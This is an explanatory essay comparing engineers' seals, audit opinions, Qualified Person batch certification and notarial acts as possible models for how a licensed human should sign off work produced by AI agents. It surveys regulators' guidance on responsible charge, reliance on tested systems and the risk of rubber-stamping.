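# Licensed Signatures and Professional Seals as a Model for Signing Off AI Agent Work

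## What a licensed signature certifies

A licensed professional takes responsibility for a document by signing or sealing it. Engineers and architects seal their drawings, auditors sign an opinion on a company's accounts, and notaries attach signed certificates to deeds and affidavits. In the European Union, a Qualified Person (QP), a named individual who works for a medicines manufacturer, certifies each batch of a drug before it goes on sale. In each case, a public authority or professional body admits people to the role and can remove them from it. AI systems now produce whole documents and designs with little human help, so firms and professional bodies have to decide who, if anyone, should sign for them.

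The question has become practical in tax preparation. In March, TaxGPT (2026), a software company, announced an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) that prepares a tax return from start to finish. The agent collects wage statements and other source documents from a firm's folders, opens the firm's tax software through a web browser, enters the data, runs the software's diagnostics and flags whatever needs human judgment. Another agent then compares the return with the source documents and lists the items most sensitive in an audit. A certified public accountant (CPA), who holds a state licence, signs off only after both agents have finished. TaxGPT projects that a 20-person firm with 2,000 returns a season would save 45 minutes on each individual return and could review five times as many. If the reviewers work the same hours, they would have a fifth of the time for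 each return.

A competitor, Black Ore (2026), reports an accuracy above 99 per cent over tens of thousands of returns. A partner at one of its customers says that a wealthy client's return, which could take several days to prepare, is now ready for review in minutes. The firm's professionals keep the final sign-off. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and even if they are accurate, they leave errors for the signer to find. If 99 per cent counts whole returns, a firm with 2,000 of them would have up to 20 wrong ones a season. If it counts single entries, a return with 300 entries would contain up to three errors. *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the US tax authority, in preliminary guidelines from June, expects firms to exercise due diligence on AI outputs.

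A return of this kind is *agent-produced work*, meaning a document, design, code change or decision that an AI system makes largely on its own. The CPA is the *signer*, the named human whose signature or seal releases the work to others. *Sign-off* is releasing work under one's own name, whether or not one has checked it. A *seal* is the mark a licensed engineer or architect puts on a document to declare professional responsibility for it. A *licence* is permission to practise that the granting body can suspend or withdraw.

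### What a signature can do

A signature can identify who is answerable, but it is not the only way to do so. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, as International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts. Air Canada was answerable even though nobody had signed the chatbot's answer. The ruling binds only the parties, but it applies an old principle that whoever acts through another answers for the act.

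A signature links a seal to a particular person, and often to a date. Since July, Nebraska licensees who apply a seal must also place their signature and the date across or beside it, according to the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *E&A Act Updated; Effective July 17, 2026*. This works only if the mark is genuine. The same board has removed individual licence numbers from its public website because people were using them to fake seals, particularly through online freelance marketplaces, according to *Individual License Numbers Removed from Licensee Lookup*.

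A signature can also certify that the signer checked something, but what to check, and how thoroughly, is often left to professional custom. *Reasonable Control* (The Legal 500, 2026), a guide to machine-assisted work for architects, describes the seal as a licensed individual's personal attestation of responsible control. Whatever tool produced the drawing, the architect owes the skill and diligence that a reasonably prudent architect would use in similar circumstances. Four US professional and regulatory bodies have published positions on AI, and all call for qualified human review, but the guide notes that none sets a nationally binding method of verification. Two architects can therefore put identical seals on AI-drafted specifications after very different amounts of checking.

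Finally, a signature can create *personal exposure*, which is what the signer stands to lose if the work proves bad: a licence, money, reputation or, in serious cases, liberty. This gives the reader a reason to believe the signer, who could lose these things by making a careless or false statement.

In the newspaper column *Human in the loop*, Ng and Ng argue that AI has removed one of the two people who used to be accountable for professional work. A preparer and a reviewer were each answerable for part of it, and the reviewer could ask the preparer how they arrived at a figure. An AI system can answer the same question, but its answer is also generated and may not describe how it actually produced the figure. It also loses nothing if the work is wrong. Ng and Ng conclude that the reviewer becomes the only accountable person in the process. This is true of the people who handle the work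 and explains why the reviewer's signature now matters so much, though the accounting firm and perhaps the software vendor may still have to pay for a mistake.

### Notarization

Identification, checking and exposure don't always occur together, and the notary's signature is the clearest case. In the United States, states commission notaries public to take oaths and witness signings. California requires a six-hour course, a written examination and a background check. According to the California Secretary of State's *Notary Public Handbook* (2025), two kinds of certificate make up most of a notary's work there.

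In an *acknowledgment*, the notary certifies that a person appeared before the notary on a given day, is who they claim to be, and acknowledged having signed the document. The person may have signed it earlier, somewhere else. In a *jurat*, the person must sign in front of the notary and swear or affirm that the contents are true. The notary then certifies the appearance, the identity, the signing and the oath, but does not vouch for the truth of the sworn statements and has no duty to check them.

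A notary also checks that the signer is willing. The *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (Uniform Law Commission, 2018), a model statute that states can adopt, requires signers to appear in person so that the notary can identify them, judge their competence, and be satisfied that they are signing knowingly and voluntarily. A notary who doubts any of these may refuse to notarize. The Iowa Secretary of State's guidance, *Notarization of Documents*, also requires the notary to ensure the signer's identity and willingness. In the US foreclosure scandal of 2010, notaries skipped these checks by certifying signings they had not witnessed.

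A notary does not certify the contents of a document. Under a California law of 2014, every certificate of acknowledgment carries a boxed notice that the notary verifies only the signer's identity, "not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity" of the document. According to the Iowa guidance, notarization does not legalize or validate a document. A California notary may notarize a signature on a document in a language the notary cannot read, but must be able to speak with the signer without an interpreter. A notary must refuse a document that is plainly incomplete, and may not draft documents or advise on which one to use.

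Notaries still face substantial liability. California notaries post a $15,000 bond, which protects the public and does not insure the notary, who remains personally liable for the full damage. A notary who willfully certifies something false in an acknowledgment faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and criminal charges, and the state can revoke the commission. The notary takes on this liability for a fee of at most $15 a signature. The liability applies to the claim about identity, so a notary who properly identifies a person signing a fraudulent contract has done the job correctly.

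A little arithmetic shows what this means for a reader who cares about quality. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 documents contain a serious error. A notary who does not read them stamps the bad ones as readily as the good ones, so 5 per cent of the stamped documents are bad, exactly as before. Now suppose that a different signer reads all 1,000, refuses half of the bad ones and none of the good ones. That signer releases 975 documents, of which 25 are bad, or about 2.6 per cent. The general rule is

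odds that signed work is good = odds before signing × P(signed | good) ÷ P(signed | bad),

where P(signed | good) is the probability that the signer signs a good piece of work, and P(signed | bad) the probability that the signer signs a bad one. For the notary the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and a perfectly genuine signature carries no information about quality. For the careful reader the ratio is 2. A signature says something about quality only so far as the signer would have withheld it from worse work.

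Notarization may still improve documents indirectly. According to Iowa's guidance, it helps detect and deter fraud, and a person who swears to a statement before a notary has reason to be truthful because others can later prove who swore. This effect depends on a human author who can be punished. An AI agent cannot take on that risk, so a signature that only confirmed the source of its work would lack the deterrent that makes notarization useful.

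The rule about contents has exceptions. Notaries in Louisiana and Puerto Rico have broader legal powers than those elsewhere, according to the National Notary Association (2015), and Florida and Alabama have a separate class of civil-law notaries who are also attorneys. Louisiana notaries often certify what a document contains, as a notary-supplies vendor explains in *Does Notarizing a Document Make it Legal?* A reader therefore can't tell from the word "notary" on a stamp what the notary looked at.

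Remote online notarization changes how the notary checks identity. When the Uniform Law Commission first drafted its current act in 2010, it rejected live video in its comments, reasoning that a notary could not identify people or judge their competence well enough through a screen. The 2018 amendments let the signer appear by live audio and video. The notary can establish identity through personal knowledge, the oath of a credible witness, or at least two types of "identity proofing", in which an outside service checks personal information against public or private data. The notary must also be reasonably sure that the document on the screen is the one the person signed. The commission's 2021 revision extended the method to paper documents signed in ink and to oaths. States choose whether to adopt these rules, and California will not allow remote notarization until its computer system is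 ready or January 2030, whichever comes first.

A notary who uses identity proofing relies on a third party's result instead of comparing an ID card with the person across the desk. The notary must also make an audio-visual recording of the act, which the model law requires the notary to keep for at least ten years by default. Anyone who later doubts the notarization can watch what the notary did. Most professional seals leave no comparable evidence of the check behind them. Even with the video and the recording, however, the notary still does not verify the document's contents.

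### Four signatures compared

The table compares the notarial act with three signatures that readers do use to judge quality. The licensing bodies are in the United States, except the QP's.

| Signature | What the signer certifies | How much the signer must have seen | Who can remove the licence | What the reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | Professional responsibility for the design | Enough to have directed and controlled the work | The state licensing board | A qualified person answers for the design and owed it professional care |
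| Audit opinion | That the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects | Samples of transactions and tests of the company's controls | The state accountancy board; a federal oversight board can also bar auditors of public companies | Large misstatements are unlikely, though small ones may remain |
| QP certificate | That the batch meets its marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice | Batch records and colleagues' reports, within a quality system | The national regulator or a professional body, depending on the country | The batch meets its approved specification, as far as the records show |
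| Notarial act | That an identified person appeared and acknowledged signing, or signed and swore | The person and the proof of identity, but not the text | The state office that commissions notaries | The named person signed |

The notary differs from the other three signers in making no claim about the document, despite watching the whole event. Auditors look at a fraction of a company's transactions, and a QP may never watch the batch being made, yet both make a claim about what they sign off and have a recognised method for supporting it. The amount each signer sees does not explain this difference, and neither does a licence at risk by itself, because all four can lose their standing.

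This table does not yet have a settled entry for sign-off on agent-produced work. A client who sees a CPA's name on a tax return will probably assume that the accountant examined the figures. But an accountant given a fifth of the usual time may have only confirmed, much as a notary would, that the return came from the firm's system and that the right people handled it. The signature would be genuine in either case, and the client could not tell from it which check the accountant had done.

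Requiring a licensed person's signature on agent-produced work might make that work credible, or it might only produce signatures by people who cannot check what they sign. Some would let only a person who directed and controlled the work sign it, a rule engineers call responsible charge. Others would let a signer rely on a tested system without checking every item, as auditors do when they give reasonable assurance and QPs do when they certify a batch. Sceptics expect that once agents produce more than anyone can read, either kind of sign-off will become *rubber-stamping*, which is signing without the checking that the signature implies. Still others would drop the individual signature for agents with a proven record and hold the companies behind them responsible instead.

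## The view that the signer must have directed the work

US licensing boards generally require an engineer to have responsible charge of a design before sealing it, which means the engineer must have controlled the work while it was in progress. Reading the finished design and finding nothing wrong with it is not enough. If boards apply the same rule to AI agents, an engineer may seal an agent's design only after directing how the agent produced it. People who hold this view think that even a careful final check comes too late.

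### Why engineers need a licence

States license engineers because most people who drive over a bridge cannot judge its design and had no say in who designed it. Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, writes in *Regulation in the AI Era* that licensure has always existed to protect the public and uphold professional standards. The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a model law for them. Under that law, an applicant must be of good character, meet education and experience requirements, pass examinations and supply five references (NCEES, *Action Items and Conference Reports*, 2026).

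These conditions protect the public only if the person who met them also did the engineering or controlled it. Otherwise one licensed engineer could seal the work of any number of unlicensed designers. Engineers call this "plan-stamping", and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considers it unethical.

### What responsible charge requires

North Carolina amended its rule in May 2024. As Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains, the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must also:

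- use real authority to change, reject or approve the work, while it is under way as well as at the end;
- know personally what the job needs, where its limits lie and what is unusual about it;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show a command of the work;
- accept full responsibility for it.

The engineer must prove this control and keep the calculations, drawings and other records that show it. Tripp, the state board's lawyer, notes that engineers could previously take charge only of their own employees. They can now take charge of subcontractors and other outsiders too, but they can't satisfy the rule by hiring people and leaving them unsupervised.

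Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge*, the evidence is what the engineer did, including choosing the working method, setting quality controls, dealing with clients, reviewing the designs and correcting errors in them.

NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* sets a more demanding test. The engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. An engineer who takes no part in the design and only reviews the finished drawings is not in responsible charge. NSPE is a professional society and can't take away a licence, but its definition is the clearest statement of the view that a final review is not enough.

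### The case for control during the work

The best argument for the rule is that an engineer who directed the work is better placed to notice omissions. A reviewer can check the dimensions on a drawing but may miss a safety feature that the designer forgot, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. An engineer who set the requirements at the start knows what the drawing should include. That engineer also knows which alternatives the team rejected and what it assumed about the site, which the finished drawing may not show.

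Control throughout the work also keeps one person answerable for all of it. The State of Minnesota describes a building project in which the main engineer's responsibility stopped at the tops of the footings and piers, and the engineer for the precast concrete took responsibility only for the individual components. No licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the overall structure until the people running the project noticed and corrected this. The same could happen if several agents each designed part of a building and an engineer checked the parts one at a time.

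The rule is easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully. A board can ask for the criteria the engineer set, the versions the engineer rejected and the reasons for each change, which someone absent during the design would struggle to produce. It can't observe how hard the engineer looked at a drawing.

Direction may also improve the work before anyone checks it. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 documents were bad, and a reader who caught half of them left 2.6 per cent of the released documents bad. Suppose the signer also directs the work and so prevents half of the errors. The review then starts with only 25 bad documents, the signer catches 12 or 13 of them, and about 1.3 per cent of the released documents are bad. In the formula, direction raises the odds that the work is good before signing, while a final check affects only the ratio that multiplies those odds. The figures are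 invented, and the gain depends on whether directing an agent prevents errors.

### One engineer, two uses of AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code of ethics to particular sets of facts. Its opinion in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, is about an engineer who used AI for two jobs and checked them very differently.

Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor Engineer A had relied on to review drafts had retired. Engineer A gave the client's information to open-source AI software and obtained a draft of the report after a few refining prompts. The engineer then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, adjusted some of the wording and sealed the report while it was still marked as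 a draft. State law in the case allowed engineers to seal drafts, but the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Signing and sealing of documents* forbids it.

For the drawings, Engineer A used a newly released AI drafting tool that the engineer had never tried. This time the engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client thought the report read as though two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied with it. The drawings had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

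The Board found the use of AI in the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject, had reviewed the draft thoroughly, had cross-checked the facts and had made changes, so the report remained under the engineer's "direction and control", as the code requires. The Board compared this review to checking an intern's draft. But it found that Engineer A had acted unethically by putting the client's private information into the software without permission and by not citing the necessary technical sources.

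The Board judged the drawings more harshly. It found that Engineer A had sealed them without being in responsible charge of what the AI tool did and produced, which was unethical. It did not object to the use of the tool itself. In its view, AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by a person. An engineer should give the AI guidelines and constraints, challenge its recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it, but Engineer A had skipped these steps.

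The opinion is hard to use as a precedent. The Board quoted NSPE's definition, under which review after preparation is not responsible charge. Yet most of Engineer A's work on the AI's report was review after preparation, and the Board accepted it. The Board did not include the refining prompts among its reasons. One possible explanation, which the Board did not give, is that Engineer A had taken part in the analysis before the software wrote anything, by monitoring the site for more than a year and gathering the material.

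The case also doesn't show what would have happened if Engineer A had checked the drawings as thoroughly as the report. The Board criticized both the weak review and the lack of direction beforehand, and the facts don't separate their effects. A defender of responsible charge can argue that direction prevents errors like the missing safety features. A critic can answer that comparing the drawings with the local regulations would have revealed the omissions, since the client found them that way or in a similar way.

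### How the Board dealt with earlier computers

The Board has relaxed a strict reading before, in its older cases. In Case 86-2, as NSPE recounts it, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that his colleagues had prepared. The Board read the words "direction and control" together as suggesting that an engineer "would be required to perform all tasks" in preparing the documents. It concluded that the chief engineer could not ethically seal plans that he had neither prepared nor checked in detail.

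Many engineers objected that this put normal practice in breach of the code. The Board later wrote in NSPE's *Responsible Charge Sealing Drawings* that the code must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard". In Case 90-6, it found that engineers could ethically seal documents they had prepared using computer-aided drafting and design, as well as documents others had prepared that way under their direction and control. The Board already expected artificial intelligence to follow, and it worried that engineers might use design software as "a crutch or substitute for judgement".

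The Board later went further in a case about site inspections. Technicians visited and photographed the sites with no engineer present, then gave all the material to a competent engineer, who reviewed it carefully and certified the evaluations. According to NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization*, this was ethical. Careful review was therefore enough for that certificate, though recording a site's condition involves fewer engineering choices than designing a structure.

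### Strict and lenient rules for AI

Licensing boards now disagree about how much control an engineer must have over AI, and North Carolina's board has taken a strict position. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved in July 2025, require an engineer who uses AI to control the work directly, oversee all input data, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. These duties apply whether the AI assists or produces the final product. Engineers may give the AI only data that a licensee has verified, and must keep records of the inputs, the processing methods and the checks.

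Texas asks for much less. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors called AI a tool that licensees may use with oversight and review. It said they should make sure the outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and should not use AI for work outside their competence. The board concluded that its existing rules covered AI. It did not ask engineers to reproduce the output or follow the software's work in progress.

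Alberta's regulator, APEGA, takes a position close to that of Texas. Under its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), engineers should treat AI results like those of a calculator or a lookup table and confirm that they are accurate and appropriate before authenticating the work. Anyone without the training to understand a tool's limits should not use it.

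In 2025, NCEES adopted a position that is stricter than Texas's but, unlike North Carolina's, does not require reproducibility. Engineers must independently check AI outputs before using them, and should document the methods, data and assumptions behind them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, passed this position on to licensees in January and reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. The board had not made the position part of state law or rules.

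In May 2026 PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, approved a more detailed guideline. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers to verify AI outputs independently, by traditional methods or professional judgment, and to keep records that an auditor could follow. They should also test a tool on problems with known answers and look for the conditions in which it fails. PEGNL accepts that full testing may not be practical for most tools built on large language models, because nobody can inspect their internal logic, and it expects more human review of their outputs to compensate. These duties concern the tool and its output much more than the engineer's part in the design.

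Regulators also differ on whether engineers must tell clients that they used AI. PEGNL requires disclosure when AI materially influences a deliverable. In Case 24-2, the NSPE Board found no general duty to disclose, though it encouraged engineers to do so when AI plays a significant role. A client who sees a seal but isn't told about the AI has no reason to ask how the engineer directed it.

Architects call their version of the rule "responsible control". In November 2024 the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) said that any regulation of AI must keep the licensed architect in responsible control, as Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024) reports. The council also planned to reassess whether its criteria for responsible control suit AI tools. Mississippi's board had already asked for a clearer and more specific definition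 of the term in 2023, according to NCARB's *FY23 Resolutions Overview* (2023).

More recent documents keep the principle without defining it much further. In July, Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) left responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. In August, ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) drew on the experience of engineering firms, insurers, lawyers and licensing representatives. A motion for the NCEES annual meeting that month proposed defining a seal as a mark showing that the professional is "in responsible control" of the document. NCEES's education committee also suggested a databank of what each state allows and courses on maintaining responsible charge when using AI.

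### Is an agent a tool or a subordinate?

The disagreement between Texas and North Carolina depends largely on whether the AI is a tool or more like a subordinate. If it is a tool, the engineer who uses it prepares the document, much like an engineer drawing on a computer in Case 90-6. NSPE's objection to reviewing finished work then doesn't apply, because nobody else did the work. If it is more like a subordinate, an engineer who reads its finished design is reviewing work they did not prepare, and is not allowed to seal it under NSPE's definition.

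An agent that receives a brief, chooses a layout, sizes the components and draws the plans has made engineering decisions, so it is hard to see it as only a drafting tool. But the existing rules were written for work done by people. In New Jersey, for example, a seal shows that the engineer gave "regular and effective supervision" to the individuals whose work affects the quality of the result. A board that wanted this rule to cover agents would have to explain what supervising an agent involves.

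Stacey Smith, a former member of North Carolina's board, wrote ten questions for engineers in 2016 that could serve as a practical test, and Tripp considers them still relevant. The table applies eight of them to two ways of using an agent. In one, the engineer writes a brief and receives finished plans. In the other, the engineer sets the design criteria and makes the agent stop for a decision at each stage.

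| Smith's question, shortened | One brief, finished plans | Criteria first, a decision at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Do you supervise whoever does the work? | No, the agent works alone | Yes, at each stop |
| Do you obtain or set the criteria? | Only those in the brief | Yes |
| Can you require changes? | Yes, at the end | Yes, before later work depends on them |
| Are you involved from start to finish? | No | Yes |
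| Do procedures assure your control? | No | Yes, if the agent cannot skip a stop |
| Did you spend enough time during the work to understand the details? | No | It depends on the time at each stop |
| Do you know the performer's abilities and methods? | Only from testing and past use | Only from testing and past use |
| Did you train the performer? | No | No |

The other two questions, about ready contact and the engineer's own competence, have the same answers in both columns. An engineer who only writes a brief and reads the result fails most of the test, but one who steers the work at each stage passes most of it, provided that the engineer makes choices while they are still open. Prompting can count as direction, but a few prompts to improve the wording of a finished draft hardly do.

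The agent's speed makes it harder for an engineer to direct the work. A human team takes weeks over a design, so its supervisor has time to think between meetings. An agent might finish the next stage in minutes, and an engineer who approves each stage as it arrives could approve them all without understanding any. Software can record every approval, which would help the engineer meet North Carolina's burden of proof, but the record would not show how much thought went into each one.

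### Is the agent like an intern?

The Board's comparison with an intern is a good guide to what the engineer should do. An engineer who sets limits, questions recommendations and refuses to accept what they don't understand is supervising properly, whether the work comes from a graduate or a machine. The intern comparison also suits an agent better than Alberta's comparison with a calculator, because a calculator makes no design choices.

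The comparison with interns is a much weaker reason to expect the supervision to succeed. A supervisor learns over months what an intern tends to get wrong and can teach them to do better. Interns also work at a pace their supervisors can follow. An agent may do a difficult calculation correctly and then leave out something any graduate would include. Its vendor may also replace the underlying model without the engineer learning how the agent's errors have changed. The Board wrote that AI cannot replicate the critical discussions, mentorship and professional development involved in a proper review.

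Defenders of responsible charge can accept all of this. If an agent's errors are harder to predict than an intern's, the engineer should direct the agent more closely, which is roughly what North Carolina requires. So the weakness of the analogy counts more against Texas's approach than against theirs.

### What the strict rule would cost

The more serious objection is that close direction would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. North Carolina's guidelines contain no estimate of how long their requirements take, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a design takes an engineer 40 hours by conventional methods. With an agent, the engineer spends 4 hours on the criteria, 6 on decisions along the way and 6 on a final check, for a total of 16. If the engineer also had to reproduce the design by hand, the total would be 56 hours, which is longer than working without the agent.

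The guidelines require only that the engineer be capable of reproducing the output "if necessary". An engineer with the skill and records to rework the design could meet this standard in about 16 hours. The engineer can't use AI programs for the reproduction, but the guidelines don't prohibit conventional analysis software, so the work need not be done by hand.

Requiring the signer to direct the work would still prevent an engineer from sealing a design that an agent reached by a method beyond the engineer's own ability, however good the design was. This would rule out some of the most valuable things an agent might do. It would also limit volume. TaxGPT's projection that a firm could review five times as many tax returns depends on the reviewer starting only once each return is prepared, and a reviewer who took part in preparing every return could not work at anything like that rate.

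People who hold this view reply that much of this lost gain was never legitimate. An agent can still save the engineer time on drafting, routine calculation and revisions, but the engineer must take the time to understand the decisions, because sealing the work assures the public that a licensed person understood them. On this view, the limit on how much one person can sign is a benefit of the rule, since it stops a firm from putting one engineer's name on more work than that engineer could control.

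This is a strong reply for new designs, where a wrong requirement at the start can spoil all the work that follows. It is less convincing when a signer could check each statement in a finished document against an independent source, as Engineer A did with the facts in the report. Experiments would have to measure how many errors careful reviewers find, and the case for requiring direction is stronger if they find few.

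North Carolina itself allows an exception that critics of this view can cite. When the engineer who sealed a document is no longer available, a successor may take responsible charge of the entire work, according to ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance*. The successor was absent when the first engineer made the decisions. The rule, as published on the legal information site Justia, still requires the successor to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. But if an engineer can acquire that knowledge from another engineer's finished plans, it isn't obvious why they could never acquire it from an agent's.

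People who hold this view can answer that the successor inherits a design from another licensed engineer, who was in responsible charge and could have lost their licence over it, whereas no such person directed an agent's design. This is a fair distinction, but anyone who draws it concedes that studying finished work can be enough when the signer has good reason to trust how it was produced. The remaining question is whether anything other than a licensed predecessor, such as PEGNL's tests on problems with known answers, could give the signer that reason.

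## The view that the signer may rely on a tested system

Drug manufacturers and auditors regularly sign for work that they did not direct and mostly did not see. They trust it because someone controls the process that produced it, tests that process and samples the results. *Reliance* means signing based on a tested system or another person's work, without personally checking each item. People who want to extend reliance to AI agents agree that a signature needs evidence behind it, but they don't think the signer has to read every document to get that evidence.

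In some kinds of work, nobody could check every item. Measuring a tablet's active ingredient destroys the tablet, so a manufacturer that tested every one would have none left to sell. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, and an auditor could not re-examine them all before the next accounts were due. Evidence about the process is then the best evidence available about the unchecked items.

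Relying on a tested system can also be a better use of the signer's time. Suppose a tax firm has 400 hours to review 2,000 returns that an agent prepared. Reading every return leaves 12 minutes for each, while examining a random sample of 299 leaves 80, which may be enough to trace the figures back to the source documents. If the reviewer finds that the agent mishandles a certain deduction, the firm can have the fault fixed and rerun every return with that deduction, including those outside the sample. A reviewer who skimmed all 2,000 might correct a few of those returns without realising that the rest had the same fault.

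Supporters add that the signer is still responsible for the decision to trust the system. The medicines industry has worked out in the most detail what that decision involves.

### How a Qualified Person certifies a batch

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the QP's duties. It is part of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making and testing medicines. Releasing a batch takes three steps. Staff first check how the company made and tested the batch. The QP then certifies that the batch complies with GMP and with the marketing authorisation, the official approval that fixes the product's specifications and manufacturing method. Only then may the company move the batch to saleable stock.

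Before certifying, the QP must personally ensure three things:

- the manufacturer's own authorisation permits the certification;
- the company has met any extra duties under national law;
- a register or equivalent document records the certification.

The quality of the tablets is covered only by a further 21 points, which the QP must ensure are met but may delegate to trained staff or third parties. Among other things, the ingredients must come from approved sources, the laboratory results must meet the specification, and the records must be complete. The manufacturing and testing processes must remain validated, meaning that the evidence still shows they work as intended. Staff must have assessed the effect of any change to those processes and investigated anything unusual about the batch.

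The Commission accepts that the QP must rely on the company's quality system, but says the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A successful test when the company installed its equipment does not meet that standard. If the QP relies on an outside auditor's inspection of a supplier, someone must assess and approve the audit report in writing, and the QP must have access to the documents behind it. The QP should know the result of any audit with a critical bearing on quality before certifying the affected batches. The company should repeat audits at intervals that reflect the risk.

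A QP must also know in detail the steps they take responsibility for and be able to prove continuous training in the product type and production processes. So a QP has to understand the work but, unlike an engineer in responsible charge, need not direct it. Several QPs may share responsibility for a batch if a formal agreement sets out who is responsible for what. Since July 2026, makers of veterinary medicines have had separate, directly binding rules that also include QP certification, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* (2026).

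Sometimes a machine mixes a batch for ten minutes longer than the approved method allows, but the product appears to be fine. The QP may consider certifying the batch only if the ingredients, packaging and finished product all meet their registered specifications. Staff should investigate the deviation thoroughly, correct its root cause, and conclude that its potential effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. They must also consider whether to add the batch to the programme that tests how the medicine ages. For a biological medicine, they must allow for the possibility that a small process change has an unexpected effect.

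Passing the final test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If an agent skipped a diagnostic check, this rule would stop an accountant from signing even a correct-looking return until someone had found out why. The accountant would also need to know that the agent ran the approved model version on a type of return the firm had tested. The accountant could not learn these things by reading only the finished return.

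### What an audit opinion covers

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly in all material respects. An error is *material* if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, which would be around £500,000 for a company with a pre-tax profit of £10 million. They test to a lower figure because several small errors can add up to a material one.

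The opinion gives *reasonable assurance*, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. To reach it, the auditor first works out where a material error is most likely. The auditor may then test the company's controls, for example by checking whether the purchasing system really blocks a payment without an approved order. Next, the auditor compares a sample of transactions with invoices, contracts and bank records, estimates from the sample how much error the whole set contains, and compares this with the threshold. Auditors use a simple formula to decide how much testing they need:

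risk of missing a material error = chance that one arises × chance that the company's controls miss it × chance that the auditor's own tests miss it.

Good controls reduce control risk, so the auditor can accept a higher detection risk and examine fewer items. But the auditor has to test the controls before relying on them. If the testing never took place, the opinion is unsupported, as US regulators found when they shut down the audit firm BF Borgers in 2024.

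A limited review involves much less work than a full audit. The reviewer mainly questions management and looks for implausible figures, and does not usually test controls or check transactions against documents. The reviewer deliberately gives a weaker conclusion, saying only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Many listed companies have a review of their half-year accounts and a full audit of their annual ones.

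The wording of a CPA's report shows whether the work was an audit or a review, but a CPA's signature on an agent-prepared tax return doesn't show how the return was checked. Supporters of reliance could reasonably ask signers to state whether they tested the agent and traced a sample of returns to their sources, or only looked for odd figures, as in a limited review.

### Auditors who use agents

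Audit firms are starting to use agents in audits themselves, so the signing partner may rely on software that decided which evidence to collect. In March the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on this. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator in the world.

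The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers three risks. The tool's output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as intended. In one example, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. Nobody asks it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall evaluation may be too favourable.

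The FRC also warns that small errors can grow as an agent's components process each other's output, and that information can become distorted even when every component works properly. A firm that tested each component separately could therefore miss the agent's worst errors. A person who approves the work at set points may also miss them, because they may misunderstand the task or accept the machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called *automation bias*.

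The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards under system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. It leaves the extent of each to professional judgment. A firm can therefore rely more on testing and less on human review, which is roughly what supporters of reliance want.

International standards are changing more slowly. In August the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB (2026)) proposed revising its standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and the response to risk, partly to keep up with technology. Comments are due by 15 December, and the final versions are scheduled for the last quarter of 2027 under the IAASB (2026) work plan. Participants at roundtables reported in February by the IAASB (2026) expected audits to move toward agents that coordinate whole workflows, with human oversight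 remaining essential. They thought the existing quality standards were sound, but wanted practical guidance on tools that are opaque, change over time or give different answers to the same question. The IAASB plans to publish guides on managing such tools through the summer of 2027.

In September 2025 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) released a report that was more than a year old. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025) says that in the report the board's own technology working group urged it to issue guidance and field-test AI. Two months later, board member Christina Ho said the PCAOB had fallen behind and that firms needed clear principles for validating models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

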